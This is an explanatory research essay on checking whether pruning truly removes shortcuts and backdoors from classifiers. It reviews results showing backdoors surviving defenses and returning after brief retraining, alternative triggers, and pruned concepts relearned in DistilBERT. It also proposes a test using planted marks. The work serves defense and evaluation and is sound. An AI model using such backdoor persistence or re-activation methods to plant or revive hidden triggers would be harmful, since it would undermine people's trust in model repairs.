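*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest insertion test on a natural shortcut. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of its validation pictures of cartons do. When the researchers overlaid a transparent watermark on every ImageNet validation picture, the overall accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

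The new watermark was worded differently from those in the training pictures, so the network was responding to the presence of a watermark and not to a particular text. An insertion test that uses only one exact copy of a shortcut could therefore miss much of the network's remaining reliance on it, because pruning might remove the response to one copyright tag and leave the response to a tag in another font or corner.

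The overall drop in accuracy is also a crude measure of how much a network relies on the shortcut. The average probability that the ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, so part of the 26.7-point drop probably has other causes, such as the watermark covering the object. In one version of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the web, overall accuracy fell by 4.4 points although the average carton probability hardly changed. Researchers can learn more by counting how many predictions change to the shortcut's own label and by running the same test on a network that never saw the watermark in training. The second test shows how much accuracy falls just because the mark covers the object.

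A shortcut can also still affect the scores when no labels change. After the defender prunes unit B in the five-unit horse-and-car layer, the car has a total of −1.8 with the red square and −3.0 without it, so the square still moves the total 1.2 toward "horse", through unit D. A less typical car with a total of −1.0 would still be labeled a horse with the square added. An insertion test should therefore report the average change in the scores as well as the number of changed labels.

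### Affected pictures get their correct label back

To measure how well a repair restores correct labels, Dunnett and colleagues use the recovery difference ratio:

RDR = 1 − η/α

Here η is the repaired network's accuracy on triggered pictures, measured against their true labels, and α is the original network's accuracy on clean pictures. A value of zero means full recovery. The table gives the medians, in percent, with ten clean pictures per class.

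| Defense | Attack success | Recovery difference ratio | Relative loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 6.0 | 56.1 | 6.2 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 25.2 | 58.5 | 0.0 |
| Invertible masks | 4.7 | 28.5 | 9.8 |
| Best-recovering fine-tuning defense | 4.8 | 33.7 | 3.6 |

Judged by attack success, Fine-Pruning did nearly as well as the invertible masks, but its shortfall in correct labels was about twice as large. For a network that started with 90% clean accuracy, the two ratios correspond to getting about 39% and 64% of triggered pictures right. A median of 6% attack success therefore went together with a median at which most triggered pictures were still wrong. (The medians come from separate rankings, so they needn't describe the same network.)

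The gap also depends on the attack. In one test on traffic signs, the invertible masks reduced attack success to 0.1% for a pasted patch and 1.0% for a faint pattern that varies between pictures. The recovery difference ratio was 4.0% for the patch but 26.0% for the pattern.

The ratio mixes several kinds of damage, because pruning may have harmed the network in general, or the trigger may cover something important. Comparing the repaired network's accuracy on the same pictures with and without the trigger would control for the general damage. A network never exposed to the trigger would again show how much harm the trigger does by covering part of the picture.

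For natural shortcuts, this check should cover every class. After pruning, the model should classify tagged cars as cars again and still classify tagged horses as horses. If pruning removes too much, the tag can start to count against "horse", as it did in one of the two-unit examples. Attack success rate can't detect this because it excludes images from the target class.

### The internal feature is gone

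A network might stop responding to a trigger but still compute most of the features it once used to recognize the trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measure this with the Backdoor Existence Coefficient. They identify the backdoor-related units in each layer of the original network, compare the backdoor's effect on the corresponding features in the original and repaired networks, and average the normalized similarity over the layers. The coefficient stayed high after various defenses even though attack success was low.

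High similarity doesn't prove that the network still uses the feature, because a layer can carry information about a copyright tag even if later layers ignore it. These leftover activations may be harmless if nobody trains the network again, but they could make it easy for the shortcut to return if somebody fine-tunes the network for a new task.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested how easily a backdoor returns after a defense seems to have removed it. They took repaired networks with low attack success and retrained them briefly on a small set of pictures, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. They call a network's resistance to this retraining its post-purification robustness, and measure it by comparing attack success before and after. Networks repaired by Adversarial Neuron Pruning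 regained about 82% attack success on average, and those repaired by the best fine-tuning defense regained about 85%.

Networks that had never had a backdoor still had a low attack success rate after the same retraining. This shows that the retraining set was too small to teach the backdoor from nothing, so the repaired networks must have kept something that helped them relearn it.

If retraining a pruned network restores the trigger's effect, the effect could return through units like D, which pruning left in place, or through pruned units that acquire new weights. Holding the pruned units at zero during retraining would distinguish between these possibilities.

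One treatment, which Min and colleagues call exact purification, did pass the test. They retrained some backdoored networks on pictures with the real trigger and the correct labels. In one set of CIFAR-10 networks, average attack success was 1.3% after this treatment and 2.2% after the later retraining. The treatment also held up against the one clean-label attack they tried. A backdoor defender rarely has the real trigger, and a defense that retrains on a reconstructed trigger was less robust. But someone who knows about copyright tags can paste them onto pictures of every class, keep the correct labels and retrain. Where this is possible, it may be a better remedy than pruning alone.

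Min and colleagues looked for an explanation in the weights. They blended the backdoored network's weights W₀ with the repaired network's weights W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁

The blend is the repaired network at t = 1 and the backdoored network at t = 0. For most defenses, attack success rose above 20% at some point after the blend became more than half backdoored. After exact purification, it stayed low until the backdoored network made up about 80% of the blend. The other defenses seem to stop as soon as attack success is low, while the weights are still close to those of the backdoored network. A defense that uses reconstructed triggers to push the weights further along this line reduced average attack success after retraining to about 5% in the same CIFAR-10 networks.

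Anyone who still has the unpruned network can try the same blend with a natural shortcut and run an insertion test at each value of t. This requires no training.

### Other inputs with the same effect

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that neutralizing the known trigger leaves a region of the network's internal feature space that other inputs can still reach. They estimate the backdoor's direction in a late layer from the average activations μ on triggered and clean pictures:

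d = (μ_trigger − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trigger − μ_clean‖

On a sample of CIFAR-10 pictures, moving the activations along d raised the average probability of the attacker's label from about 7% to nearly 100%. The researchers then searched for small changes to each picture that both raise this label's score and move the activations along d. They call these changes alternative triggers.

After two defenses that retrain the network, the original trigger succeeded only 8% to 21% of the time, close to chance in most cases. The alternative triggers succeeded 63% to 87% of the time. They also often worked after retraining on the original trigger with correct labels, although Min and colleagues found that this prevents the backdoor from returning.

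The two tests may disagree because they measure different things. Small, carefully chosen changes can fool many networks that have no backdoor, and Tao and colleagues found natural triggers in every ordinary model they searched. Before any repair, a search that optimized only for the attacker's label, without using d, succeeded more than 96% of the time for three of the four CIFAR-10 backdoors. Abad and colleagues found that the original triggers had almost no effect on clean networks, but they didn't report searching those networks for alternative triggers. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the 63% to 87% comes from the backdoor and how much from an ordinary weakness.

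The invertible masks have a similar problem. Dunnett and colleagues attacked their repaired traffic-sign networks by adjusting the trigger after the repair, and the attack success rate rose to between 19% and 98% in ten settings. They compared the masks with two other defenses, but not with clean networks.

For natural shortcuts, the useful idea in this work is to try other inputs. The reworded watermark is a natural alternative trigger that people can find without an optimization algorithm. A pruned horse classifier should be tested with tags in several languages, sizes and positions, and with logos, captions and dates. If it still classifies cars as horses when these are present, pruning has removed only one version of the shortcut.

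### Concepts that come back

Language models also relearn what pruning removes. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, researchers trained models to mark names of people, places and organizations in text. They ranked all neurons by how differently each responded to place names and other words, pruned the top half, and retrained the models on the original task.

Pruning neurons in DistilBERT, a small language model, cut its F1 score for finding names from 0.937 to 0.034. F1 combines the share of names the model finds with the share of words it marks as names that are names. After two passes through the training data, the score was back to 0.915. The neurons that replaced the pruned ones were often in earlier layers, and many had previously responded to related concepts. A check limited to the pruned layer would miss some of this recovery, so the search for shortcut units has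 to cover the whole network again after any retraining.

This is weaker evidence than the backdoor result that some of the concept survived pruning. The task requires recognizing place names and the training data are full of them, so even a network with no trace of the concept would have learned it. The original models needed only three passes to learn the whole task, so recovery in two is less surprising. In a second model, pruning random neurons reduced performance more than pruning the place-name neurons did, so the ranking may have partly selected neurons that respond to place names but contribute little to the task.

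If the retraining data still contain the natural shortcut, the network can relearn it whether or not pruning left part of it behind. Comparing the pruned network with one never exposed to the shortcut, after retraining both on the same data, would show how much any remaining part contributes to relearning.

### No other feature has taken its place

Pictures often contain several shortcuts, and a network that loses one may rely more on another. Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to measure this. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture also has an urban or country background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background matches the car in 95% of pictures, and so does the object. Both match in 90.25% and neither does in 0.25%.

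The background gap is the accuracy expected if test pictures had the same mixture as the training data, minus the accuracy on pictures where only the background is misleading. The object gap is calculated the same way from pictures where only the object is misleading, and the combined gap from pictures where both are. In the invented example below, someone has corrected the network's reliance on backgrounds.

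| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training mixture | 97% | 95% |
| Only the background misleading | 82% (gap 15) | 92% (gap 3) |
| Only the object misleading | 88% (gap 9) | 78% (gap 17) |
| Both misleading | 66% (gap 31) | 72% (gap 23) |

The object gap has nearly doubled, so the network now depends more on cows and fire hydrants, even though worst-group accuracy rises from 66% to 72%. Worst-group accuracy can't show this increase because it is taken only from the last row.

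Li and colleagues found this pattern in many methods, including some designed to correct shortcuts, and named it after the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. For example, training on ImageNet pictures repainted in different styles makes texture less useful, but it may increase reliance on a watermark. Adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 40 points after ordinary training and by 52 points after training on repainted pictures, which suggests a stronger reliance on it. However, the overall drop in accuracy shrank from 26.7 to 17.3 points, so whether the watermark became more important depends on the measure.

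Pruning can also increase a network's reliance on a shortcut. Linhardt and colleagues write that retraining on a small sample can teach a network new shortcuts, whereas their method can only reduce its sensitivity. That is true of each unit's output, but not always of a feature spread over several units. In one of the two-unit examples, pruning a unit made the shortcut's contribution larger. Even if no contribution grows, the decision depends on the remaining features once the tag is removed, and these may include another shortcut, such as the grass under the horse. The risk is greater if retraining follows, as it does in fine-pruning and PruSC.

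The measurement also works only for shortcuts that a user thinks to test for, such as backgrounds, borders and colors. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models that learn from examples in a prompt, lists how shortcuts influence one another as an open problem, and describes it as harder when the shortcuts are unknown.

### A test for a pruned classifier

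A developer can combine these measurements into one test. The test needs a positive control, a case where the developer already knows the right answer. For pruning, this can be a shortcut that the developer plants.

The developer adds a mark to some training pictures of one class and leaves their labels correct, as in clean-label poisoning, because most natural shortcuts agree with the label too. One mark isn't enough. Anyone who had tested single-unit pruning only with the corner mark on the digit 8 would have missed its failures with the other three features. The controls should vary in two ways:

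- **Frequency.** The mark could appear on 2%, 20% or 90% of the class in different training runs. The pictures used for pruning should contain it about as often as they contain the natural shortcut.
- **Overlap with core features.** A small mark in a corner probably overlaps little. A tint over the whole picture may overlap more, and a pattern that resembles part of the object more still. The developer can check this by comparing the directions in which the mark and the core feature change the activations.

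Each combination needs its own network, since several marks in one network could strengthen or weaken one another. The developer also trains a network without any mark for comparison. Before pruning, the developer has to confirm with an insertion test that the network uses the mark, because networks often fail to learn clean-label marks, and removal can't be tested on a shortcut the network never learned. The developer then uses the mark to choose the units or the stopping point only if they can use the natural shortcut in the same way.

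The steps after pruning are to run the insertion test in every class, measure accuracy by group, and briefly retrain a copy of the network on data that include a few marked pictures. Each group needs enough pictures to give a useful estimate of accuracy. With 100 pictures in a group, an accuracy of 80% is uncertain by about 8 points in either direction. The table shows invented results for a classifier of horses, cars and boats, with a mark planted on horses.

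| Measurement | Before pruning | After pruning | Never exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked cars labeled "horse" | 80% | 6% | 5% |
| Marked cars labeled correctly | 18% | 71% | 90% |
| Loss of accuracy on unusual backgrounds | 10 points | 19 points | 10 points |
| Marked cars labeled "horse" after short retraining | 85% | 62% | 14% |

This network would meet only the first of the four claims. Pruning worked almost perfectly by the measure in the first row, but the network now classifies nearly a quarter of the marked cars as boats and depends more on backgrounds, and a little retraining restores most of the mark's effect.

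If a method fails on an easy control, such as a rare corner mark that is absent from the pictures used for pruning, there is little reason to trust it with a natural shortcut. Passing is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the method can remove a feature with that frequency and overlap from that kind of network, and that the stopping rule allows enough pruning to do so. The natural shortcut may still be present in the same network. Exposure minimization almost completely removed the effect of the planted corner mark on the digits, but not that of the colored patches on the skin lesions. The two networks also differed in size and task, so the results may not differ because one feature was planted and the other was natural.

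A natural shortcut can vary more from picture to picture than any mark, involve more layers, or build on a concept the network needs. Adding an easy mark might also make the network rely less on the copyright tag, the shortcut the mark is supposed to test. The developer should therefore also run the pruning method on the unmarked network and measure the natural shortcut there as directly as possible.

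How directly we can test whether a shortcut has been removed depends on the shortcut. For a copyright tag, inserting real tags gives better evidence than using any planted mark. Pasted marks least resemble features such as backgrounds or a person's age, although a planted control is more tempting for these. The best evidence for them is accuracy on real pictures that contradict the shortcut, such as waterbirds on land, even if collecting enough pictures takes more work than the pruning.
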